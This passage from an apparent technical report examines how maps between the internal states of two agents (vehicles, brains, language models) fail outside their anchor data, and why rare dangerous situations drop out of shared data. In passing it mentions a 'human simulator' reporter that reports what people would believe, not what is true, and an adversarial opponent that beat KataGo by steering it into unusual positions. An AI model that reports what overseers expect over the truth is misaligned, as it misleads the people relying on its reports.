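If no shuffle did as well, p is 0.001. If A and B are unrelated, the real pairing is just one more shuffle and could come anywhere in the ranking, so it would be among the best 5% no more than 5% of the time. Gröger and colleagues use this formula with 200 shuffles, so their smallest possible p is about 0.005.

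The refitting in step 3 is easy to skip, but the test is misleading without it. If an engineer fits one map to all 50 real pairs and then scores that same map on shuffled pairs, the error is zero on the real pairs and large on the shuffled ones, even if B's vectors are dice rolls. The result therefore looks highly significant. Gröger and colleagues study similarity scores rather than translation maps, and recompute the score for each shuffle. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) is closer to the procedure above, since it shuffles the class labels and recomputes a linear classifier's cross-validated accuracy.

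For each shuffle, the engineer also has to repeat any other tuning done on the data. Someone who compares two 30-layer networks might try all 900 pairs of layers and report the best one. The best of 900 will look good by chance, so the engineer has to run the same search on each shuffle and record the best score. Gröger and colleagues build this into their test, applying the same shuffle to every layer, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adopts their procedure.

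The test also assumes that the anchors are interchangeable when there is no relation, which is usually false for anchors from a single drive. Over one afternoon, A's camera image might darken while B's battery warms. The two are unrelated, but both drift steadily, so the real pairing fits well and hardly any shuffle does. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), which works with recordings of brain activity, therefore slides one whole sequence along the other and wraps the end round to the start. This keeps the order within each sequence, though a sequence of n time windows allows only n − 1 such shifts. An operator with many separate drives could also shuffle whole drives.

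### What the permutation test cannot rule out

Suppose we run the test on the appearance map with the 1,000 road anchors, holding out some of them. With the real pairing, the map predicts B's grip correctly every time. After a shuffle, about 20% of roads have low grip whether they look wet or dry, so the refitted map does best by always predicting normal grip, and is right about 80% of the time. No shuffle comes close to 100%, so the appearance map gets a p of 0.001, the same as the correct map.

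The arithmetic is correct. The null hypothesis is that A's and B's vectors are unrelated, and in these anchors they are strongly related. A small p rules out chance as the explanation of the fit, but it isn't evidence for grip over appearance. More anchors of the same kind would only make p smaller.

A different shuffle can control for a suspected confound. The engineer could exchange B's vectors only between roads that look alike, wet with wet and dry with dry. In the original 1,000 anchors, every dry-looking road has normal grip, so these exchanges leave B's grip coordinate unchanged. Every shuffle then ties with the real pairing on grip, and p is 1. These anchors therefore contain no evidence of a link between A's grip coordinate and B's beyond what appearance explains.

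*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* also designs its shuffle around the claim being tested. To test whether a direction in state space keeps its meaning from one experimental condition to another, it reorders the coordinates separately within each condition, which destroys any direction the conditions share. In both cases, researchers can design the restricted shuffle only if they have already thought of the confound it tests for.

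### Correspondences too coarse to fix a meaning

Even if the operator has plenty of anchors, and every feature that anyone thought of varies independently, it can still be unclear what one of A's states stands for. Suppose one state occurs both on ice and on clear plastic film lying on the road, which A's sensors can't distinguish from ice. The state could stand for ice, or for "ice or whatever looks like ice to A".

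Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces its best-known form to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. The problem arises for any theory on which a state stands for whatever reliably causes it. Ice and film both reliably cause A's state, so on such a theory the state stands for "ice or film", and A was right about the road with the film on it, even though most people would want to say that A made a mistake.

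Fitting to anchors runs into the same difficulty, because it treats B's state at the same moment as the correct translation of A's. Suppose A has the same vector at 100 anchors, 95 on ice and five on film, and B can tell the two apart. B records a grip of −6 on ice and 0 on film, so least squares translates A's state as −5.7. That may be good enough if B only needs to drive safely. But if the operator wants to know what A took the road to be, the five film anchors are bad data, because they pair A's mistake with B's correct state.

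Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the problem to the claim that large networks are converging on a shared picture of reality. The evidence for that claim is that different networks place the same inputs in similar arrangements. They argue that this evidence can't determine what a state represents, or distinguish a correct representation from an error that happens to correlate with it.

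In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine made a more radical argument about translation between human languages. He imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit". The linguist can then ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and record whether the speaker agrees or disagrees. The stimulations that prompt agreement and those that prompt disagreement together make up what Quine called the sentence's stimulus meaning, and "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" may well have the same one.

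That still doesn't determine what the word "gavagai" applies to. It could be rabbits or brief temporal stages of rabbits, since anyone who sees one also sees the other. The encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman 1908* explains why asking whether this is the same rabbit as that one doesn't help. The linguist first has to translate the words for "is the same as", and translating them as "is a stage of the same animal as" would fit the speaker's answers equally well. Quine concluded that two translation manuals can both fit everything speakers are disposed to say, in every possible situation, and still contradict each other. He added that sentences closely tied to what people can see and hear leave less room for this.

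The models that Roeder and colleagues studied allow a similar trade-off. Their answer probabilities depend only on the products f(x)·g(y). Multiplying every state vector f(x) by an invertible matrix M and every answer vector g(y) by the inverse transpose of M leaves all the products unchanged, so nobody could discover M from the models' answers alone. An engineer with enough anchors can recover M, because anchors include the state vectors themselves. Quine's linguist has no comparable data. If a map satisfied T(f_A(x)) = f_B(x) on every possible road, B would drive from A's translated states exactly as it would from its own observations, even if Quine was right that translation between languages is indeterminate. His argument has more force when someone wants the translation in words.

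### How far simplicity and causal tests narrow the choice

The usual reply to both arguments is that we can favor the simpler candidates. "Rabbit" is simpler than "rabbit stage", and "ice" is simpler than "ice or film".

Preferring simpler maps doesn't resolve the road example, because the map with u = 1 and v = 0 is exactly as simple as the one with u = 0 and v = 1. Simplicity also depends on the coordinates. A might represent "looks like ice" with a single coordinate while "is ice" has to be computed from several, in which case preferring simple maps would favour appearance.

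Causal tests are stronger. Quine's linguist can run one by asking a question, presenting a stimulus, and asking again. If the answer changes, the stimulus probably prompted the change. Quine limited his linguist to observing the speaker's behavior, but an engineer can look inside A. The engineer could pour diesel on a dry test track and see which of A's coordinates changes, then overwrite that coordinate on a clean road and see whether A brakes.

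Fodor's own 1987 solution is also causal. He proposed that film triggers the ice state only because ice does. If ice stopped triggering the state, film would stop too, but not the other way round, so the state stands for ice. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. An engineer might roughly test for this by retraining copies of A, one without ice and one without film, but a retrained network may organise its states differently, which would make the comparison hard to interpret.

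Another family of replies, which Landau and Keren trace to Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, holds that a state stands for whatever its history gave it the function of indicating. The standard objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. Swampman has no history, so on this view his thoughts would be about nothing. Nicholas Shea replies that Swampman would acquire contents as he learned from success and failure, which suggests that training could give a network's states their contents too.

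But A's training history may favour the wrong content. If people labelled A's training photographs "slippery" by eye, then training rewarded A for detecting what looks slippery to a labeller, even when the labeller was mistaken. A reporter that answers with what a person would believe instead of what is true has the same fault, and is called a human simulator. Landau and Keren also stress what the rest of the system does with a state. If A's brakes depend on the state and A skids when it's wrong, that is some reason to think the state represents grip.

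Philosophers still disagree about how much these theories achieved. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* says they made important progress, but reports that three philosophers its author met considered the whole project a failure and the disjunction problem unsolved. An engineer doesn't need a general theory. The difference between two readings of a state matters only if they would call for different behaviour in some situation, and a causal test can decide between them if someone can set up that situation.

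A test can easily separate ice from film, since anyone can lay film on a test track. No test could separate ice from temporal stages of ice, but the difference is harmless because B should brake for both. The hard cases are readings that differ only in situations that nobody has foreseen or can safely set up. "The road is clear" and "the sensors report a clear road" agree whenever the sensors work, and in every test of a sensor fault that A was built to recognise. They differ only when the sensors fail in some other way.

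## How far fitted maps have failed in measured cases

To measure how badly a map fails outside its anchors, researchers need the target agent's state vectors from the region left out of the fit. Vehicle B has none from black ice. In a laboratory, though, researchers can show both agents all the observations, fit the map on one part of the data and test it on another. They have done this with human brains, language models and word vectors. The results range from no measurable loss of accuracy to an error nearly five times that of a constant guess.

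### Brain responses to a film and to still pictures

Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011), in *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*, scanned 21 people while they watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. Every three seconds, the scanner recorded activity at 1,000 points in a part of the brain that responds to faces and objects, giving a state vector of 1,000 numbers for each person. Brains differ in the fine detail of this activity, so the twelfth number in one person's vector doesn't correspond to the twelfth in another's. Their method, hyperalignment, fits an orthogonal map from each person's vectors into a common space, where different people's vectors for the same moment of the film end up close together. Applying one person's map and then the inverse of a second person's map translates the first person's vectors into the second's.

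The same people also viewed still pictures. Ten of them saw seven categories of faces and objects, such as dog faces, shoes and houses, and the other eleven saw six animal species. The researchers trained a classifier on data from everyone in a group except one person, then used it to identify what that person was looking at. With maps fitted on the film, it was right 63.9% of the time for faces and objects and 68.0% for animals. Classifiers trained on the person's own data did about equally well (63.2% and 68.9%). Lining up the brains by anatomy alone gave 44.6% and 37.4%.

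Maps did badly in the reverse direction, when they were fitted on pictures and the classifier had to pick out an 18-second segment of the film from more than 1,000 others. Maps fitted on the face and object pictures gave 17.6% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for film-fitted maps in the same ten people. For the animal pictures, the corresponding figures were 28.3% and 74.9%. Chance was below 1%, so the picture-fitted maps did transfer something. But anatomical alignment gave 32.0%, averaged over all 21 people, so a map fitted on the wrong observations may well have been worse than no fitted map.

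An orthogonal map has to rotate all 1,000 directions, but seven categories determine where only a few of them go. When the researchers kept only the directions in the film-fitted space that varied most across the face and object pictures, accuracy on the animals was 55.0%. It was 73.9% when they kept the directions that varied most across the animals. The maps were the same in both cases, so the difference came from which directions were discarded.

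However, the film had advantages over the pictures besides variety, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Accuracy kept improving until the researchers had used about 85 minutes of film, so the amount of data mattered too. Film scenes also evoked more distinctive brain responses than still pictures did, which makes them less noisy anchors. In addition, the experiment measures classification accuracy, and a classifier can pick the right category from a fairly inaccurate translation.

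The pictures may also have been within the film's support. To test whether the film-fitted maps depended on the film showing the same things as the pictures, the researchers removed every scene with a monkey, dog, insect or bird, plus the 30 seconds after it, and fitted the maps again. Accuracy on the animal pictures hardly changed (67.1% compared with 67.6%), so a map can work for birds and insects without any among its anchors. This is probably because other scenes vary brain activity along the same directions, in which case the remaining scenes still covered the region of state vectors that the animal pictures produce.

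A narrow set of anchors can work better than a broad one. Maps fitted on the animal pictures themselves gave 76.2% on those pictures, significantly better than the 68.0% from maps fitted on the film. For faces and objects, the two kinds of map did about equally well.

*Hyperalignment* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020) reviews tests of film-fitted maps on other data. The maps improved the agreement between brains for short clips of animals performing actions. They also predicted, from other people's scans, where a person's face-selective areas lie and how that person's visual cortex is laid out. The evidence that film-fitted maps carry over is therefore much broader than it was in 2011. The review cites only the 2011 experiment for the failure of maps fitted on controlled stimuli. It also notes that nobody had yet established how widely maps fitted on scans of resting brains apply.

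### Two domains and twenty pairs of language models

With language models, researchers can measure the error of the translated vector directly. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, fitted affine maps from each of five language models to each of four smaller ones, which makes 20 pairs. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and GSM8K, which contains arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. For each pair, they fitted a map on 200 questions from one set and tested it on 100 from the other, then swapped the sets and repeated the test.

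Their measure is R², the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − Σ‖bᵢ − T(aᵢ)‖² / Σ‖bᵢ − b̄‖²

Here b̄ is the average of the target's own vectors over the test questions. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that always returns b̄ scores 0. A negative score means the map does worse than this constant guess.

| Map fitted on | Tested on TruthfulQA | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.34 | −3.83 |
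| GSM8K | −1.73 | 0.26 |

These are averages over the 20 pairs. All 40 cross-domain results were negative, and the worst was −8.17. On the arithmetic questions, the map fitted on TruthfulQA had about 6.5 times the squared error of the map fitted on arithmetic. On the TruthfulQA questions, the map fitted on arithmetic had about 4 times the squared error of the map fitted on TruthfulQA.

The fits within a domain were modest, which isn't surprising with so few anchors. The largest source model has state vectors of 8,192 numbers, so 200 anchors leave at least 7,992 directions uncovered. The fits were still better than chance, since R² within a domain fell to −0.27 and −0.22 when Armstrong and colleagues shuffled the pairing before fitting.

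They conclude that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy "geometrically orthogonal latent subspaces", but a difference between the two domains' average vectors can produce an R² like −3.83 whatever the angles between their subspaces. Suppose the target's vectors for arithmetic questions have a variance of 1 around their average, and this average lies at a squared distance of 4 from the average for TruthfulQA questions. A map that ignores its input and always returns the TruthfulQA average would then have a mean squared error of 1 + 4 = 5 on arithmetic, and therefore an R² of 1 − 5/1 = −4.

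The results by model point the same way. When the target was Qwen-1.5B, the score from TruthfulQA to GSM8K was between −7.87 and −8.17 for all five source models. When it was Phi-3-Mini, all five scores were between −1.81 and −1.93. A map that mostly returns the average of its own domain would give this pattern, because its score depends on how far apart the target places the two domains and hardly at all on the source. None of the controls shifts the averages to match before scoring, so the size of this effect is unknown. (Such a correction would need some of the target's own vectors from the new domain.)

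An R² of −3.83 also can't be converted into a number of wrong answers. Within each domain, Armstrong and colleagues blended the translated vectors into the target model's own state while it answered questions that the source had got right and the target had got wrong. This corrected about 25% of the answers on average, a figure inflated by using the best of 128 settings for each pair. The correction rate on TruthfulQA had almost no correlation (−0.07) with R². For the cross-domain maps, they report the vectors' errors but not how the vectors affected the target's answers.

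### Nine domains and the effect of adding anchors

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, gives a different account of the cause. It used 11 language models (110 ordered pairs) and nine domains, including law, programming and Spanish text. Each map was fitted on 600 prompts from one domain. Halfway through the networks, the maps averaged an R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight domains. R² was negative for 90% of the 72 combinations of a fitting domain and a different test domain. It was again lowest for maps fitted on TruthfulQA and tested on GSM8K, at −3.82.

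The researchers then fitted one map on all nine domains. It reached an R² of 0.47, nearly as good as the nine separate maps. A single matrix could not have done this if the domains needed incompatible maps. When the researchers left one domain out and fitted on the other eight, R² on the missing domain was −0.62. They conclude that the earlier maps failed to extrapolate, and that these failures disappear once the anchors include the domain. The evidence supports this explanation better than the idea that the domains have separate geometries.

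The nine-domain map used 5,400 prompts. With 600 prompts spread over the nine domains, R² was only 0.27, so an operator who widens the coverage without collecting more prompts gets a worse map for the original domain than a narrow map would have provided.

As a control, the researchers also fitted a map on the mixed 600 prompts after shuffling the pairing, so that there was no correspondence to learn. It scored −1.44, presumably because it returns something close to the average over all nine domains, which is far from the average of any one. By that standard, the single-domain maps (−1.94) did worse than a map that had learned nothing, while the map fitted on eight domains (−0.62) carried some information to the ninth. Zero is a demanding baseline here because a map must get the new domain's average right to reach it.

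### Rare words

Fitted maps have also failed in translation between human languages. A word-vector model gives each word a list of numbers based on the contexts it appears in. To translate, an engineer fits a linear map on pairs from a bilingual dictionary, applies it to a new word and looks up the nearest word in the other language. Engineers have usually taken these anchor pairs from the most frequent words.

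Braune, Hangya and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Bilingual Word Embeddings on the Long Tail*, built tests of rare and specialised words and found that the best methods of the time failed on them. Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Forget the Long Tail!*, studied rare forms of words in ten languages, such as the Spanish *habláramos*, from the common verb *hablar* ("to speak"), and found that accuracy fell considerably on these forms. These results predate today's language models and describe a translation method more than the current state of machine translation.

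They also mix two causes of error. The map was fitted on other words, and rare words have poor vectors. If a word's vector is roughly an average over the contexts in which it occurs, a word seen four times has about ten times as much random error as a word seen 400 times. Even a perfect map would then translate the rarer word wrongly, and better anchors wouldn't help.

An experimenter could separate the causes by deleting most occurrences of a common word from the text, recomputing its vector and translating it with the old map. The word's meaning wouldn't have changed, so any new error would come from the poor vector. If words treated this way still translated much better than naturally rare words, poor vectors would explain only part of the loss. Czarnowska and colleagues provide weaker evidence, having improved translation of the rare forms by adding a simple grammatical constraint when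 they trained the maps. This suggests that the vectors contained information the original maps had missed.

The nine-domain experiment avoids this difficulty. Adding a domain to the map's anchors restored the fit for that domain without changing the models' vectors for it, so poor vectors can't explain the improvement.

### Maps that carried over to new uses

Maps fitted on general text have also worked for purposes that nobody had in mind when fitting them. Sadeghi and Becker's experiment on truthfulness and sentiment used 12,800 neutral texts as anchors, made by using each of 6,400 Wikipedia sentences both whole and cut in half. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of above-chance performance, which slightly overstates the transfer because the target's own probes were close to the maximum score. On a scale that doesn't compress near the maximum, the transferred probes kept 65–79%. The transferred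 steering directions had 44–93% of the effect of the target's own.

The concept texts, which were about truthfulness and sentiment, were at least partly outside the anchors. The translated vectors were clearly worse on these texts, with an R² of 0.13–0.47 compared with 0.48–0.70 on neutral text, but the probes still worked.

This is less contradictory than it looks, because Sadeghi and Becker judge a probe by how well its scores rank texts that have the concept above texts that don't. If the map makes the same error on every text in the new region, every score shifts by the same amount and the ranking stays the same, but R² would drop sharply. A constant error also leaves a steering direction unchanged, because the direction is a difference between two states and the error cancels. It would affect a vehicle that relies on an estimate of how much grip is left. A constant error of 3 in that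 coordinate would make ice register as dry road.

The anchors also resembled the later uses in other successful cases. Bello and colleagues fitted their maps on data similar to the models' training data, which probably covers most of what the models know, including dogs. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, probes worked on average without retraining, and the researchers collected no target states beyond those used to fit the map. The same maps transferred only some reply languages well, perhaps because the anchors covered languages unevenly or because the smaller model handles some languages better than others.

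Armstrong and colleagues' follow-up study tests the role of coverage most directly, because it changes the anchors while keeping the map's use fixed. One use was to transfer a direction for choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers found this direction in the source model from 50 labelled questions, by subtracting the average state for wrong answers from the state for the right one. They transferred it to the target and picked the answer whose state lay furthest along it. Choosing answers with the target's own direction is more accurate than taking the target's ordinary answers, and the table gives the share of this gain that the transferred direction reproduced. ARC is a set of science questions. The last column gives the accuracy of a transferred probe that distinguishes positive film reviews from negative ones. Chance is 50%, and the target's own probe scores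 89.5%.

| Anchors | ARC gain | TruthfulQA gain | Review accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic questions only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus similar texts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| The same, plus texts from the test datasets | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

The additional texts had no labels, and the researchers kept them separate from the test items. A direction that affects whether a model refuses a request showed the same broad pattern.

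The 16% for ARC is the most instructive number because the general anchors already included 600 ARC questions. Those anchors were questions alone, while the direction works on states that arise after a question and a proposed answer, so the anchors covered the subject but not the kind of state. The animal pictures were the opposite case. After the researchers cut those kinds of animal from the film, the subject was new but the states were apparently familiar. An engineer who checks coverage by reading a list of topics could therefore overestimate or underestimate it.

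The study also derives why poor coverage weakens a transferred direction. The researchers fitted their maps by ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on large entries to least squares. Write δ for the source direction and X for the matrix of anchor vectors, shifted so that they average zero. The coverage score is

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′X

For the 100 road anchors, X′X has 100, 100 and 1 on its diagonal. With λ = 1, c is 100/101, or about 0.99, for a direction along speed and 1/2 for a direction along grip. If A's and B's coordinates are equal, the fitted map preserves 99% of a change in speed but only half of a change in grip, so it maps a grip of −3 to −1.5.

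Across models, anchor sets and random seeds, the rank correlation between coverage and the reproduced gain was 0.71 for ARC and 0.68 for TruthfulQA. The correlation between coverage and success with film reviews was 0.45. But among pairs of models that used the same anchors, coverage didn't predict which would do well. The derivation also assumes that one linear relation holds for both the anchors and the new states, which nobody can check in a region without paired data.

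Researchers can make a test harder by removing close relatives of the anchors. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation between language models on some concepts and tests it on others that share no word stem with them, so the map can't succeed on "runner" merely because "run" was an anchor. But a word with a new stem may still vary only along directions the anchors cover. None of the successes described here shows a map working along a direction its anchors didn't cover.

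### The cases side by side

In the table below, the fourth column gives the error when the anchors include the test region, and the fifth gives the error with only the anchors listed. For neutral text and frequent words, the fourth column instead gives the same map's error on the region it was fitted on. Percentages, used for brains and film reviews, are the share of items misclassified. Plain numbers are squared errors divided by the variance of the test vectors (1 − R²), so always guessing the average test vector would score 1.

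| Case | Anchors | Test region | Error inside | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brains | film | faces and objects | 37.1% | 36.1% |
| Brains | film | animal pictures | 23.8% | 32.0% |
| Brains | face and object pictures | film segments | 34.2% | 82.4% |
| Brains | animal pictures | film segments | 25.1% | 71.7% |
| Language models, 20 pairs | TruthfulQA | arithmetic | 0.74 | 4.83 |
| Language models, 20 pairs | arithmetic | TruthfulQA | 0.66 | 2.73 |
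| Language models, 110 pairs | one domain | eight other domains | 0.52 | 2.94 |
| Language models, 110 pairs | eight domains | the ninth domain | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| Answer-choosing direction | ordinary questions | ARC questions with answers | 12% of gain lost | 84% of gain lost |
| Sentiment probe | ordinary questions | film reviews | 10.4% | 18.3% |
| Language models, neutral text | Wikipedia sentences | truthfulness and sentiment texts | 0.30–0.52 | 0.53–0.87 |
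| Word translation | frequent words | rare words and forms | lower | considerably higher |

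## Why dangerous situations are missing from the shared data

In the experiments above, researchers chose which observations to leave out of the fit, but an operator of delivery vehicles has much less choice. Some situations are missing from the anchors, often because of how dangerous they are.

### Selection probability

Let p(x) be the share of driving time that situation x takes up. The selection probability s(x) is the chance that x, once it occurs, ends up among the shared observations. A situation has to pass both hurdles to become an anchor, so the anchors follow the distribution

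q(x) = p(x)s(x) / Z, with Z = Σ p(x)s(x)

Z is the overall share of situations that become anchors, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 1% of driving moments are icy, and half of the ordinary moments become anchors but only one in 200 icy moments does. Z, the share of all moments that become anchors, is then 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.005, or about 0.495. Icy moments make up 0.00005/0.495 of the anchors, or about 0.01%, which is a hundredth of their share of driving.

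If the operator knows s(x), the standard correction is to multiply each anchor's squared error by 1/s(x). An ordinary anchor then counts 2 and an icy one 200. Among 10,000 anchors, about one is icy, and it contributes 200 to a total weight of roughly 20,200, which brings ice back to 1%. In general,

Σ q(x) × error(x)/s(x) = (1/Z) Σ p(x) × error(x)

because s(x) cancels. It can only cancel where it is above zero. A situation with s(x) = 0 produces no anchors, so there is nothing to reweight, and the sum on the right leaves that situation out.

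Reweighting is unreliable even where s(x) is positive. In the example, a single anchor represents all icy driving, and any recording error in it gets the same large weight. The operator also has to estimate s(x), which requires some record of the situations that didn't become anchors. Even a perfect correction only restores p(x), so an event that takes up a millionth of driving time still gets a millionth of the weight.

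### Overlap and Heckman's selection problem

Statisticians who estimate the effects of treatments have the same requirement, which they call overlap or positivity. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states it as 0 < e(x) < 1, where e(x) is the probability that a patient with characteristics x took a certain drug. If nobody over 80 took the drug, the data can't show what it does to people over 80. *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (2021) rules out any meaningful causal analysis in regions without positivity. A translation map needs only the lower bound, s(x) > 0, because it does no harm if every occurrence of a situation becomes an anchor.

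Overlap is harder to achieve when x has many components. Strict overlap requires e(x) to stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) proved that this requirement limits how far the treated and untreated groups can differ in their average characteristics, and that the limit tightens as the number of characteristics grows.

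Some situations can be nearly absent from the recorded data because small differences in how often each feature is recorded multiply. Suppose situations have 100 independent yes-or-no features, and each feature is present in 60% of the recorded situations but 50% of the unrecorded ones. A situation with none of the features is then (0.4/0.5)¹⁰⁰, or about one five-billionth, as common among the recorded situations as among the unrecorded ones. State vectors often have hundreds or thousands of components, so a slight bias in each could leave some regions with almost no recorded data.

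One response is trimming, which *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) describes as dropping the records in the region without overlap. The analyst then has a sound answer for a smaller population. Vehicle B would get no translation on ice, which is better than getting "uneventful road", but B still wouldn't learn how slippery the road is.

Selection causes a different problem when it depends on the value that the map has to predict. If A's grip and B's grip are linearly related and selection depends only on A's state vector, least squares gives the right map on average, however lopsided the selection, provided the anchors vary in every direction. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, analysed the bias that arises when selection also depends on the value being predicted, and applied his method to women's labour supply. Wage data exist only for women who have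 jobs, and a woman who would earn little is less likely to take one, so recorded wages are higher on average than the wages all women would earn.

The same thing can happen to the vehicles. Suppose that when A records a grip of −3, B's grip is −2 or −4 with equal probability, so that −3 is the right translation on average. At −4, B crashes and its log burns. Every surviving pair then links −3 to −2, and a map fitted to a million such pairs would still return −2. In symbols, if b = wa + u, where u is B's deviation from the linear relation, the surviving anchors follow

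E[b | a, selected] = wa + E[u | a, selected]

and least squares ignores the last term. Heckman's method estimates that term from a model of how cases get selected, then includes it in the regression. To build such a model, the operator would need to know about the drives that left no usable pair.

### Rarity

Rare events would be scarce among the anchors even if s(x) were 1 everywhere. Suppose an event takes up one frame in a million and the operator has 100,000 shared frames. On average they contain 0.1 frames of the event. The chance that they contain none is

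(1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

To have a 95% chance of at least one, the operator would need about three million shared frames.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that frames are independent. At ten frames a second, a three-second skid fills 30 frames. If one frame in a million shows a skid, there is only one separate skid per 30 million frames on average, so 100,000 frames have about a 99.7% chance of containing no skid.

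Pairing makes usable data even scarcer. Suppose both vehicles go through the event, but each independently records it one time in ten. Both then record it one time in 100, so a usable pair arises once in 100 million frames, or nearly 2,800 hours of driving by both vehicles in the same place. The two recorders may not be independent, though. If hard braking triggers both, B might nearly always record when A does, and a usable pair would arise closer to once in 10 million frames.

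Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that the rarity of dangerous situations is the root of the safety problem in automated driving. They put the fatality rate of an automated vehicle as safe as a human driver at about one per 100 million miles. Existing datasets don't make up for this rarity. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) point out in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* that recordings of everyday traffic often contain only typical behaviour.

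Liu and Feng also show that rare events are hard to learn from even when the data contain them. A neural network learns by following a gradient, the change to its weights that would most improve its average performance on the data. Let ρ be the share of critical frames, and suppose ordinary frames contribute only noise to the gradient, as strong as the noise in critical frames. Then averaging over all frames gives a gradient estimate with at least 1/ρ times the variance it would have if ordinary frames counted as zero. If one frame in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. The assumption about noise is most plausible early in training. An engineer who trains a neural translation map on all frames at once would probably face a similar problem.

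### Other ways that danger drops out of the data

Skilled agents avoid dangerous situations, which makes those situations rarer in their data. ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990, learned to steer by watching a human driver. The driver stayed in the lane, so the recordings had no examples of the recoveries ALVINN needed to make when it drifted. Pomerleau had to create these examples by altering the camera images to look as if the vehicle were off course. Avoidance lowers p(x) rather than s(x), so reweighting by 1/s(x) doesn't help. As agents improve, their data can also cover danger less well. If A learns to take another route on freezing mornings, its new logs will contain fewer observations of ice than its old ones.

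Sometimes s(x) is low because situation x destroys the agent or its record. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald used the damage on planes that came back to work out how vulnerable different parts of an aircraft were. He had to allow for the planes that were lost, because planes hit in a fatal place could not be inspected.

Developers also deliberately remove hazardous material from training data. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations trained language models from scratch after filtering out text related to biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about that subject than unfiltered ones but did about as well on unrelated subjects. Filtering seems a sensible precaution, but it leaves little to fit a map on between a filtered model and an unfiltered one in this area. An engineer could still show both models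 the same hazardous text and pair their state vectors, but the filtered model would be in the same position as B on ice.

Companies often have reasons to keep incident data private, such as liability and competition. In October 2023, a robotaxi owned by Cruise hit and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to the federal road safety regulator and later admitted to filing a false report. If A and B belong to different companies, both companies must release their recordings of a crash for it to provide a shared anchor.

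In other cases the recordings exist but nobody can say for certain what they show. For LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of about 1,000 chest scans, four radiologists looked for lung nodules. At least one of them marked 2,669 lesions as nodules of 3 mm or more, but all four agreed on only 928. LUNA16, a benchmark that uses these scans, counts only the nodules that at least three of the four accepted. Doubtful cases therefore don't count as nodules, although a doubtful spot on a lung may be an early cancer. Labels matter for a translation map when a person has to decide which observations belong together. (States that no human can judge at all are a harder problem.)

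These losses multiply. If half the logs survive, their owners share one in ten of those, and someone labels and pairs half of the shared logs, then s(x) is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025. If the rate at any stage is zero, s(x) is zero, however much the operator improves the other stages.

Adversaries change the queries and leave the anchors as they are. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human and learned mostly from games against itself. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat it. The opponent was weak by ordinary standards, but it won more than 97% of its games by steering KataGo into unusual positions, such as a large group of stones that forms a ring. A low p(x) therefore doesn't protect against someone who can choose x. For example, someone can repeatedly set up a road situation that arises only once in 100 million frames of ordinary traffic.

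### The anthropic shadow

An event can also destroy everyone who might have recorded it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimating the risk of such events from historical frequencies leads to underestimates. Nobody can find a catastrophe in Earth's past that would have prevented humans from existing, so the historical record isn't a fair sample of what could have happened.

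Let P be the probability of a catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption, in some period of the past, and let Q be the probability that humanity survives one. Given that humanity still exists, the probability that the catastrophe occurred is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. The true probability, 0.5, is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical frequencies for events that would certainly have wiped out humanity.

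They see a possible sign of the effect in the record of impact craters, which contains no very large recent ones. They treat erosion, which removes mainly old craters, as a separate, additional loss. By their criteria, the shadow affects only hazards that could have destroyed humans or their predecessors, that are sufficiently uncertain, and whose estimated frequency rests largely on evidence from Earth. They note that asteroid surveys now matter more than craters for estimating impact risk, and a survey of the sky doesn't depend on which impacts humanity survived.

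Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. To illustrate, suppose Q is 0.1 and the record shows two eruptions in 22 periods, neither of them fatal. The table compares a world where P is 1/11, which matches the record, with a world where P is 1/2.

| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/11 | Probability if P = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
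| No fatal eruption in 22 periods | 15% | 0.0002% |
| Two eruptions, given that none was fatal | 1.9% | 28% |
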